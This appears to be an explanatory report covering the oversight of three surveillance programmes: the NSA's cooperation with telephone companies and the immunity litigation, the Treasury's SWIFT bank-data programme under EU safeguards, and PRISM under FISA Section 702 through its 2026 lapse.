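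These figures are an incomplete measure of the programme's value. Mueller said he would not judge such a programme by its percentage of hits, which is reasonable when one success might prevent a massacre. Intelligence successes also rarely come from a single source. But the secrecy that kept overseers out also made the programme less useful. FBI agents complained that the leads lacked detail, and CIA officers said that too few working analysts had access. Some analysts with access found other sources quicker and clearer.

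### Hepting v. AT&T

On 31 January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T in San Francisco on behalf of the company's customers, in a case named after one of them, Tash Hepting. Klein's documents became the main evidence in the case. The customers alleged that AT&T had violated FISA, other federal privacy laws and the Constitution. Some of those laws set minimum damages of $1,000 or more per person, so with millions of customers the suit could have cost AT&T billions.

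The government was not a defendant, but it intervened to ask Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the case. It argued that the subject of the suit was itself a state secret. It also argued that, without secret evidence, the customers could not prove their claims and AT&T could not defend itself. For example, AT&T could not confirm that it had helped the NSA, let alone produce a letter saying its help was legal.

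Walker refused on 20 July 2006, reasoning that a fact cannot be a state secret if the public already knows it. Bush and Gonzales had described the interception programme themselves, and AT&T had said publicly that it helped the government when the law allowed. The programme could hardly have operated without a company of AT&T's size. But Walker did not let the customers demand evidence about call records at that stage, because the government had neither confirmed nor denied collecting them.

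AT&T also argued that it deserved immunity because it had acted in good faith for the government. Walker rejected this too, writing that if the customers' allegations were true, no reasonable company could have thought such sweeping surveillance legal. He pointed out that the 1978 law already protected a company that had a proper certification, and that AT&T could say whether it had received one without endangering national security.

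Walker let the suit against AT&T proceed, whereas the state secrets privilege had stopped the protesters' case after SHAMROCK. The outcomes differed mainly because the government had refused to admit intercepting any particular protester's messages, while Walker could cite the president's public statements about the surveillance. The government and AT&T appealed, and dozens of similar suits against telephone companies came before Walker. The appeals court heard arguments in August 2007 but had not ruled when Congress intervened.

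### The immunity law, step by step

Bush signed the FISA Amendments Act on 10 July 2008. The Senate had voted 66 to 32 against removing the companies' immunity from the bill. The act did not declare that the companies had obeyed the law. It created a procedure for ending the suits:

1. The attorney general certifies to the court that the company falls into one of several categories. It may have had a court order or a proper certification, or it may never have provided the alleged help at all.
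2. A special category covers the programme that began in 2001. The company must have helped with an activity that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 to detect or prevent terrorist attacks. It must also have received a written request from the attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency or one of their deputies, stating that the president had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful.
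3. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines the certification and supporting documents in private. The customers cannot see the secret material, and the judge cannot reveal in a public order which category applied.
4. The judge must dismiss the suit unless the certification lacks "substantial evidence". The judge does not decide whether the surveillance was legal or whether the company reasonably believed that it was.

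The special category closely matched the letters the NSA had sent. It required only that someone had told the company the activity was lawful, so even the March 2004 letters, which relied on the president's own counsel, could qualify.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certifications that September, and Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009. The customers appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They argued that Congress had given the executive power to cancel their legal claims with too little guidance on when to use it. They also said that the attorney general was not a neutral judge of a programme his own department had approved, and that secret evidence denied them a fair hearing.

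The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity law on 29 December 2011. The judges held that Congress may change the law that governs pending suits, and that the act gave the attorney general enough guidance by specifying what he had to certify. They also found that the customers had received a fair process because a court still reviewed the evidence. They stressed that the immunity protected only the companies, so people could still sue the government. On the same day they revived *Jewel v. NSA*, in which AT&T customers had sued the government. The Supreme Court declined to review the immunity ruling in 2012.

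### For and against immunity

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and could not judge the terrorist threat for themselves. The companies had letters assuring them that the president and attorney general considered the programme legal, but the state secrets privilege stopped them from showing the letters to a jury. Supporters thought it unfair to make a company pay billions for a decision that the president had taken. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Democratic chairman, read the letters and approved immunity by 13 votes to 2 in 2007.

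This argument is strong for the autumn of 2001 and weaker for each year after that. By 2003 Company C was worried enough to ask for the attorney general's own opinion. These companies had large legal departments and had worked under FISA for more than twenty years, so they knew what a valid certification looked like. A court could also have examined whether they acted in good faith. Senators proposed letting the FISA court decide whether each company had acted reasonably, or making the government the defendant in the companies' place, but the Senate rejected both ideas.

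Supporters of immunity also warned that companies would stop cooperating if they faced lawsuits for helping. In 1975, Levi and Tordella had warned that naming the telegraph companies would have the same effect. Snider later concluded that cooperation had continued, with more lawyers involved and with written agreements signed by the responsible officials. Companies A and B volunteered in 2001 while FISA's penalties were in force, which supports his view. Other companies declined because of liability, which is evidence against it, but FISA, the 1978 law, was meant to make companies decline requests that lacked proper authority. Immunity was most useful to firms that had accepted such requests, since a company with a court order or a valid certification was already protected.

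Opponents of immunity argued that Congress was removing the only deterrent aimed at firms. A company considering a doubtful request in the next crisis would know that Congress might protect it afterwards, while a company that refused, as Qwest did, would gain nothing. Immunity also ended customers' chance to obtain documents and testimony from the companies. In exchange, Congress ordered the inspectors general to review the programme. They interviewed about 200 people from government and the private sector, but they had no power to compensate anyone, and their public report named no companies.

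The Ninth Circuit had said that people could still sue the government, but such suits achieved little. An Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, had accidentally received a secret document indicating that the NSA had listened to its lawyers. In 2010 Walker ruled that the government had violated FISA and awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each. The Ninth Circuit overturned the award in 2012 because Congress had never agreed to let people sue the United States for damages under that part of the act. *Jewel* lasted until 2022 without any court deciding whether the surveillance was legal, largely because the evidence was secret.

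### What the 1978 law achieved

FISA failed at its main task in 2001, when the president ignored the court and three large companies helped him without the documents the act required. The act's penalties were a weak deterrent while the programme was secret and the attorney general, who would normally prosecute violations, had approved it.

The act still influenced people's behaviour inside the programme. Gonzales told investigators that the attorney general's signature mattered partly because the companies needed to know that he had approved. At least one company stayed out because it feared liability. Baker insisted on telling Lamberth because information from the programme could end up in applications to the FISA court, which would not have existed without the act. When Goldsmith and Mueller decided that they could not go along with the White House, they could cite a statute, whereas in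 1945 the telegraph companies overruled their lawyers because they hoped for a promise from the attorney general.

FISA worked best after the press had exposed the programme. Customers then had a clear legal claim, Walker had a standard for judging AT&T's defence, and the administration had a court it could return to. In 2008 Congress kept that court and restated that FISA and the criminal wiretap laws were the exclusive route for such surveillance. But the law deterred companies only if customers could sue them, and Congress had now shown that it would block such suits when the companies had helped in a crisis.

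## SWIFT: bank transfer data with outside overseers in the room

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began collecting records of international bank transfers from SWIFT, a Belgian company. The Treasury used compulsory orders from the start, unlike the NSA, which asked telephone companies to volunteer. The programme is still running, and people from outside the US government now check every search the Treasury's analysts make and can block individual searches.

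### Subpoenas to a Belgian cooperative

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a bank-owned cooperative based near Brussels. When a customer of a bank in Madrid pays someone in Karachi, the banks use SWIFT to send the payment instructions, which typically include names, account numbers and the amount. SWIFT doesn't move the money itself. By 2006 nearly 8,000 financial institutions were using it.

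SWIFT stored these messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, in case it lost either. Because of the American copy, a US subpoena could reach even the messages for a payment between two European banks. The Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and sent SWIFT administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval. The subpoenas covered whole categories of messages rather than the records of named suspects. SWIFT copied the messages to a separate database, which Treasury analysts searched.

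SWIFT complied but bargained over the terms. The Treasury agreed to search the data only for terrorism investigations and to let an outside firm audit the searches. By 2003, according to The New York Times, SWIFT's executives were so worried about liability that they were ready to pull out. Senior officials, including Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, persuaded them to stay. In return, SWIFT could station its own representatives beside the analysts, with the power to block searches.

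None of the telephone companies is known to have won similar terms. SWIFT got its terms while the programme was still secret, so it can't have been trying to impress customers. It probably had more to fear from the law, because complying with a US subpoena was no defence under European privacy rules. The Treasury also had reason to compromise, since a court fight over the subpoenas could have exposed the programme.

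### The central banks and the privacy regulators

A group of central banks, led by the National Bank of Belgium, oversees SWIFT because a breakdown there could disrupt payments around the world. SWIFT told them about the subpoenas in 2002, and they neither intervened nor alerted the privacy regulators. Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), defended this before the European Parliament in October 2006. He said the group's job was to protect financial stability, which the subpoenas did not threaten. The group had no authority over privacy, he added, and professional secrecy prevented its members from passing on what they knew.

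Trichet was probably right about the group's legal powers. But this meant the independent bodies that knew about the transfers had no duty to protect bank customers, while the regulators responsible for protecting them were unaware of the transfers. In 2007 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also objected that the ECB was itself a SWIFT customer and so shared responsibility for what happened to the data in its own payments.

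The New York Times revealed the programme on 23 June 2006, although the Bush administration had asked it not to. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law. In November, the data protection authorities of all the EU countries reached a similar conclusion and held that the banks using SWIFT were partly responsible. SWIFT had argued that it only carried messages for the banks. The regulators answered that it had made the important decisions itself when it complied with the subpoenas and negotiated over them.

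Neither finding stopped the transfers. In 2007 the Treasury gave the EU written assurances about its use of the data, and the EU later appointed a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to verify them. A longer investigation led the Belgian commission to conclude that SWIFT had complied with the law after all, and it closed the case in December 2008. The regulators' privacy objections had more effect on SWIFT's engineering, and were part of the reason it decided to keep messages between European banks on European servers only.

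### The European Parliament's veto

The new system started on 1 January 2010. American subpoenas to SWIFT's US operation could no longer reach the European messages, so the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to get them.

EU governments had signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009. The next day the Lisbon Treaty took effect and gave the European Parliament the power to reject such agreements. Many members suspected the governments of rushing to bypass Parliament, and thought the privacy protections were too weak. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, lobbied for the agreement, but Parliament rejected it on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. The governments acknowledged, in a text quoted in Statewatch's *EU-USA*, that the EU therefore could not become a party to the agreement and that its provisional application had to end.

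Europe's leverage depended on both where the data was stored and Parliament's veto. If SWIFT had kept a full copy in the United States, the Treasury could have ignored the vote and kept subpoenaing the data. Without the veto, the EU's governments would have kept the interim agreement because they valued the intelligence.

In March the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed new negotiations and promised to keep Parliament fully informed, according to EUbusiness' *New EU-US negotiations on bank data transfers on the cards* (2010). The revised agreement required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check American requests, and added a Commission-appointed overseer to those SWIFT already had at the Treasury. But according to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the key concession in winning Parliament's support was that the EU would develop its own system for analysing the data in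 Europe, so that it could eventually stop sending the messages in bulk. Parliament approved the agreement on 8 July by 484 votes to 109, and it took effect on 1 August 2010.

### From request to result

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how the safeguards worked between December 2018 and November 2021. Analysts could search only data that the Treasury had already obtained through bulk requests, which it normally made once a month. Each request specified the types of message and the regions to be covered. It could not include euro payments within the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which covers most ordinary transfers between European accounts.

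The Treasury sent Europol a copy of each request with evidence of current terrorist threats, about 136 pages on average. Europol had to confirm that the data were necessary and that the request was as narrow as possible. Its data protection officer advised on each request. Once Europol approved, SWIFT was legally required to deliver the data. Europol handled 33 requests in the three years and took about two days on each.

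To find out who had paid for a suspect's journey to Syria, for example, a Treasury analyst had to enter the existing evidence linking the suspect to terrorism, or the software would not run the search. The agreement prohibited data mining, so the analyst couldn't look through everyone's payments for suspicious patterns. The system also cancelled any search that might return more than 10,000 leads.

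Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and one appointed by the Commission could watch the search as it ran or review it afterwards. They could demand more evidence or block the search. They reviewed every search within one working day, and the Treasury passed nothing on until they had finished. Separate auditors, also working for SWIFT, monitored security and the deletion of old data. If the search found a relevant payment, an investigator received a summary as a lead. Nobody could use the summary directly as evidence in a criminal trial, so investigators had to find admissible proof elsewhere.

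The analysts ran 29,807 searches in those three years. The overseers queried 697 of them and blocked 114 for being too broad, about one in 260 of all searches. European authorities asked for 508 searches of their own, and 44 of these did not go ahead because there was too little evidence of a link to terrorism.

A low rate of blocked searches could mean that analysts were careful because they knew someone was watching, or that the overseers were easily satisfied. The figures don't show which is true, but the overseers' 697 queries suggest that they were reading what they approved. Unlike the safety board for nuclear weapons plants, which could only advise, they could also block searches they objected to.

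### Europol's weak check

The overseers had no say over how much data reached the Treasury. Europol was supposed to control that, but its record is less convincing.

Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of national data protection authorities, inspected the first four requests in November 2010. It found them too abstract for anyone to judge whether the data were necessary, yet Europol had approved all four, according to Statewatch's *EU-USA SWIFT DEAL* (2011). Treasury officials had given Europol some information orally. The blog The European Citizen (2012) explained that the inspectors could not tell whether these briefings had filled the gaps, because they had no record of them.

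The paperwork later improved. The EDPS took over supervision of Europol in 2017 and examined six requests in 2019. He concluded that Europol was generally verifying them well but made eight recommendations, according to eucrim's *Compliance with Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme Agreement*. The Treasury also made some cuts after its own annual evaluations, such as dropping two types of message that had produced few useful leads. But by the 2022 review, Europol had never found that a request broke the rules.

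The agreement requires narrow requests, but the programme needs large amounts of data to search, because the Treasury doesn't know in advance which names it will need. Better paperwork could not fix this conflict, which the supervisory body had pointed out by 2013. The body added that most of the people in the data were not suspects, and that legislators had to decide whether this was proportionate, as Statewatch reported.

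Europol also benefits from the transfers it approves. It received almost half the programme's leads in the three years to November 2021. It initiated 52 of the European search requests and ran campaigns encouraging national police forces to make more. The 2022 review defended Europol's role by arguing that a police agency has the expertise to assess terrorist threats. That is fair, but a judge could take advice from Europol without depending on the leads. The Commission itself stressed that Europol must keep its counter-terrorism work separate from its checks on transfer requests.

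### What the reviewers could see and say

The joint reviews are the main source of public information about the programme, and the Treasury controls much of what they contain. The EU's reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements and could face criminal penalties for breaking them. They could read some documents only at the Treasury, which also saw their report before publication to identify secrets. Two officials from data protection authorities took part in the 2022 review, but as experts for the Commission. The reviewers checked 20 randomly chosen searches in detail and found no violations, though the Treasury withheld some details because of continuing investigations.

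Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a suspect who learned of a search could change banks. Keeping the size of the bulk transfers secret is harder to justify. The Treasury argued that terrorists could use detailed figures to learn which message types and regions to avoid. Without a total, though, outsiders can see how often analysts search the data but not how many people's payments they hold.

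After a complaint that Europol was publishing too little, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, asked to see a 2012 report by another EU body that had inspected Europol. The report examined whether the American requests were necessary and proportionate. Europol refused because the United States would not consent, The Register (2015) reported.

Ordinary bank customers know even less. They will never hear that their data was searched, so few are likely to complain. The agreement lets them ask, through their national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but nobody did so in the three years under review. Nobody had ever brought a claim for redress in the United States either.

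The secrecy also makes the programme's value hard to judge. The 2022 review credits it with an important role in investigating a terrorist attack in Vienna, among other cases. These examples are good evidence that the data can help, but the authorities that use the programme selected them. European police also often failed to tell the Treasury whether its leads had been useful.

### After Parliament gave its consent

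Parliament lost most of its leverage once it had approved the agreement. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA was accessing SWIFT's data outside the agreed process. That October, Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the resolution was non-binding, as Out-Law News' *Deal for transferring payments data from the EU to US* noted. The Commission questioned the Americans, accepted their assurances and left the agreement in force. After its initial five-year term, the agreement renews automatically each year unless one side gives notice, so its supporters don't need to win another vote to keep it.

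The 2022 reviewers asked whether those assurances still held. They reported being assured that no US agency had taken SWIFT's data in Europe except under the agreement. In its written reply, printed in an annex, the Treasury affirmed the earlier assurances but made that specific statement only about itself, whereas the allegation had been about the NSA.

The United States has its own watchdog for such programmes, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In November 2020 its chairman praised the programme's design and privacy protections, and the board's staff made four non-binding recommendations. Andrea Jelinek, who chaired the EU's board of national data protection authorities, responded within weeks. Propp recounts in Lawfare that she objected to the scale of the transfers, called keeping the data for up to five years "very problematic" and asked for a review of the whole agreement.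 The American board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

The agreement was still in use in February 2026, when the European Commission published its new counter-terrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026). The bulk transfers had also continued, because the Commission had decided in 2013 not to propose the European system that Parliament wanted. *ProtectEU* revived the idea, with a study due to start that year and a target of 2030. In 2010 Parliament had wanted the system so that less data would go to the United States, but *ProtectEU* does not mention ending the transfers and proposes the system to close gaps in what investigators can trace. The system would cover cryptocurrency and the SEPA payments that the 2010 agreement left out.

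## PRISM: internet companies under secret orders

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in July 2008, in the same act that gave the telephone companies immunity. The section lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. PRISM collects messages under Section 702 from internet companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. These companies act under compulsory orders, as SWIFT does, but unlike SWIFT they never learn what the agencies do with their customers' messages. The FISA court, Congress and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board are responsible for checking how the agencies use them. The board, a small federal watchdog, also reviewed the SWIFT programme.

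### From certification to search

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the procedure still applies under a court approval that runs until March 2027. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, gives a detailed official account in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. They attach rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. A FISA court judge checks these documents against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and can approve them for up to a year, but does not approve individual targets. This system allows far more surveillance than the individual orders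 that FISA originally required. In 2025 those orders covered an estimated 606 targets, compared with 349,823 under Section 702.

Suppose an NSA analyst wants the emails of an arms dealer in Dubai. The analyst must record why the email address probably belongs to a foreigner outside the United States and why it is likely to produce an approved kind of intelligence. Justice Department lawyers review the decision afterwards.

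The government serves the dealer's email provider with a directive, a written order to assist, and tells it which address to collect from. The provider then delivers the messages. It can challenge the directive in the FISA court. If it simply refuses, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt.

If the dealer writes to someone in Ohio, the agencies get that message too. They can later search their stored messages for the Ohio correspondent's name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. At the NSA, a lawyer must first approve the search term. At the FBI, the person searching must write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to its full national security investigations. These targets made up about 3 per cent of the total in 2025.

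The Oversight Board examined the classified PRISM programme and found in 2014 that the government sends a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company must hand over the matching communications. Many people still believe that PRISM gave the NSA unrestricted access to the companies' servers. The belief comes from slides that Edward Snowden leaked to The Washington Post and The Guardian in June 2013. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, which denied giving any such access. The wording was probably meant to distinguish PRISM from "upstream" collection, in which telephone companies help the NSA take messages from cables.

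In 2011 the FISA court said the government was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91 per cent of them from internet companies through PRISM.

### Yahoo refuses

In late 2007, Yahoo received secret directives under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, and refused to obey them. The government asked the FISA court to compel it to comply.

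Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. No judge had approved the individual targets or found probable cause to suspect them. The 2007 law also covered anyone reasonably believed to be abroad, including American citizens. (Congress changed this in July 2008 by requiring an individual court order to target an American overseas.)

The case depended largely on whether the government's internal rules protected people well enough. The government filed its certifications and its procedures for choosing targets with the court in secret. Yahoo's lawyers could not read them, so they had to argue that the safeguards were inadequate without knowing what most of them were.

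Judge Reggie Walton ordered Yahoo to comply on 25 April 2008. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay compliance until the appeal was decided, but the courts refused. The government then proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week, which would have cost Yahoo about $26 million in the first four weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA court, ruled against Yahoo that August. It accepted that Yahoo could assert its customers' rights, which was a gain for people who did not know about the surveillance. But the judges held that the government needs no warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance, and that its procedures made the surveillance reasonable. They wrote that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm", though Yahoo could hardly have found any because the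 government held the evidence.

The judges also relied on the government's assurance that it kept no database of information collected incidentally about Americans who were not targets. Searches for Americans' messages later became the most disputed part of the programme.

The court published a censored opinion in January 2009 without naming Yahoo. Yahoo could not reveal that it was the company in the case until the court allowed it to in 2013, and the government did not release most of the case file until September 2014. In the meantime, according to The Washington Post, officials used the ruling to persuade other companies that the courts had already settled the question.

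The case partly supports both theories of corporate resistance. Yahoo, a large firm, fought the government in court, as Rozenshtein would expect. It could do so because the government had served a formal order, which Michaels considers essential. But Yahoo had to argue without seeing all of the government's submissions, and its defeat made it harder for other companies to refuse.

### The companies after 2013

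The leaks put the companies' foreign business at risk. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were also copying traffic between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, without the companies' knowledge. Google and Yahoo encrypted those links. Apple changed its phones in 2014 so that it could no longer unlock most of the data on them, and WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016.

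End-to-end encryption limits what a directive can obtain, since a company can't hand over messages it can't read. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, points out that account details and connection records are still available, as are cloud backups if the company holds the keys.

Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn also asked the FISA court for permission to publish how many secret orders they received. Under a January 2014 settlement with the government, their transparency reports could give the figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 999, and after a delay. Twitter sued for the right to publish more precise figures and lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2023.

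Yahoo may have become less willing to contest government orders. In 2016 Reuters reported that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all its users' incoming email for information the government wanted, and that its executives had decided not to contest the order. Yahoo called the report misleading and said no such scanning existed on its systems. If Reuters was right, a company's past resistance is a poor predictor of what it will do under different managers.

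The new encryption did not stop the programme from growing either. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to almost 350,000 in 2025. The agencies may get less from each target than they used to, but the published figures don't show this.

### Advocates in the secret court

In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection of domestic call records and gave the FISA court a panel of outside advocates with security clearances. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. The advocate can argue for privacy and, unlike Yahoo's lawyers in 2008, can usually read the secret procedures.

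That year an advocate, Amy Jeffress, objected to the FBI searching Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan upheld the searches, but he told the FBI to report any in which its staff looked at an American's information. Advocates had more success in 2018, when Judge James Boasberg found that the FBI was failing to record which searches concerned Americans. The government appealed, but the Court of Review upheld the record-keeping requirement in 2019. Investigators could then count these searches and check them more easily.

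The advocates' main weakness is that they appear only when a judge appoints them. The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 lets the court appoint more than one advocate to a case.

### What the court and the Oversight Board found

The FISA court has found serious violations throughout the programme's life. In 2011 Judge John Bates learned that upstream collection was picking up as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The NSA changed its procedures, and in 2017, after more violations, it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

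A court opinion from April 2022 described "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI, and the redacted version recorded more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI said most of these searches came before it tightened its rules in 2021 and 2022.

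The judges could impose remedies because the programme needed their approval every year. In February 2025, for example, the court refused to approve a new certification on drug trafficking until the NSA and CIA tightened their rules on Americans' information, ODNI reported. The court approved the revised version in April. But the judges learn about violations mostly from the Justice Department and the agencies, so they can learn late, or never, about those the government overlooks.

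The Oversight Board can examine the whole programme instead of one application. Congress created it after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a body. No more than three of its five members can come from one party. It has access to secret material but can only report and recommend. In January 2014 it reported that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of domestic call records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. This finding helped the campaign to end the bulk collection.

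The Oversight Board's July 2014 report on Section 702 was much more favourable. The Board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable. In about 30 cases the programme had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 it had helped an existing investigation. But the members thought that collecting an unknown number of Americans' messages, and searching for them, brought parts of the programme close to being unconstitutional.

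By its second report, in September 2023, the programme had almost three times as many targets. All five members still wanted Congress to renew it. The three Democrats recommended that the FISA court approve each search for an American's messages, while the two Republicans thought this would be too slow and other reforms would be enough. In the year to November 2021, the FBI had used about 3 million search terms linked to Americans, well over half of which concerned possible victims of a single foreign cyberattack.

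The number has since fallen sharply, as the figures from ODNI's reports show. The FBI counts from December to November.

| Year | Estimated foreign targets | Search terms linked to Americans (FBI) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

ODNI attributes much of the fall to technical controls and greater caution among staff. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number could be much higher (Goitein, 2026). Even so, a fall of more than 90 per cent in three years is hard to explain by poor counting alone. Court rulings, bad publicity and the threat of losing the programme probably made the FBI more careful.

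### The warrant dispute

Supporters of the current system argue that the FBI needs no warrant to read data the government already lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares searching this data to looking up a suspect's tax return in an investigation. It adds that the FISA court has held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

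The analogy is imperfect because people know they are sending their tax returns to the government. In February 2025, in a terrorism case against Agron Hasbajrami, a federal judge in Brooklyn became the first to rule that such searches can require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that an appeal was pending in March 2026.

In April 2024, a proposal to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 vote. Congress instead passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years. The act put the FBI's new approval rules into law and banned most searches made only for evidence of a crime. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in it.

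The same act let the government compel more companies. In 2022 a company whose name is still secret had persuaded the FISA court that it did not meet the law's definition of a provider, and the Court of Review agreed the next year. The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned a data centre. Congress then extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

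Goitein warned that the definition covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The Justice Department promised to use it narrowly, but that promise doesn't bind later administrations. A bill to narrow the definition was before Congress in 2026. Unlike Yahoo, the unnamed company had won in both courts, but Congress undid the result within about a year.

### The emptied watchdog

President Trump began removing the Oversight Board's three Democrats on 21 January 2025, the day after he returned to office, when the White House emailed members asking them to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not resign and lost their posts, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

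LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing in their *Complaint* (2025) that the removals did not help the president carry out any policy, because the Oversight Board cannot block one. They said the removals only denied the board a quorum and deprived Congress of information. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) noted that the law does not expressly protect members from dismissal. The two therefore had to rely on the board's purpose and design.

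The case went to Walton, the judge who had ordered Yahoo to comply in 2008. In May 2025 he ordered that LeBlanc and Felten be reinstated. He wrote that a power to fire members at will would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It later paused the appeal until the Supreme Court had decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

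On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the chief justice's reasoning that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power". LeBlanc and Felten can answer that the Oversight Board exercises hardly any, since it makes no rules and punishes nobody, but the ruling clearly weakened their position. The appeal still appeared to be undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to preserve the board's independence.

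Williams said soon after the removals that limited "sub-quorum" work would continue, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025). In September 2025 the Oversight Board published a review which found that the agencies had updated their policies to meet a 2022 order on foreigners' privacy. But the board cannot start new projects without a quorum, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. A report from one member of the president's party is also less likely to persuade sceptics than the earlier reports, which members of both parties worked on.

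### What the agencies would lose

The agencies have a strong case for the programme as a whole. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The agencies use it against spies, weapons traffickers and hackers as well as terrorists. Many foreigners use American email services, and seeking an individual order for each of nearly 350,000 targets would be slow or impossible.

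The 60 per cent figure measures how often the information appears in the briefing, not how much the president would miss without it. The Oversight Board's 2014 findings are better evidence, because its members read the case files and were willing to call another programme useless.

Neither kind of evidence shows whether a warrant should be required, because agencies could keep collecting foreigners' messages even if they needed a judge's permission to search them for an American's messages. The better argument against requiring a warrant is that some searches are meant to protect people. In 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly for that purpose, for instance to find out whether hackers had targeted someone. A judge could not easily find probable cause against a victim. This argument supports an exception for victims, but it doesn't apply to the 3,934 terms the FBI used that year for people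 it was already investigating.

### Congress lets the law lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House leaders tried to renew it for five years, and then for the 18 months that Trump had demanded, but both votes failed. Congress extended it only to 30 April, according to NHPR (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. A second extension, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111, lasted until 12 June.

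Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI temporarily. Democratic support for an extension collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The last attempt to pass one failed, and the law expired.

Supporters of Section 702 have to win a vote whenever it is due to expire, whereas the SWIFT agreement renews itself unless one side objects. This gives Congress leverage, but letting the law expire doesn't end collection immediately. The FISA court approved another year of collection in March 2026, and existing directives remain in force until that approval runs out. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) supports this reading by citing the FISA court's 2008 decision in Yahoo's case, which held that directives outlived the temporary law of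 2007. Companies therefore still have to comply, and they keep their protection from lawsuits when they do.

The privacy group EPIC (2026) described the court's March ruling as finding significant compliance problems involving Americans' constitutional rights. In April the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the ruling within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review significant FISA court opinions for release, a period that would have ended in September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Without the ruling, nobody outside government can judge how serious the violations were.

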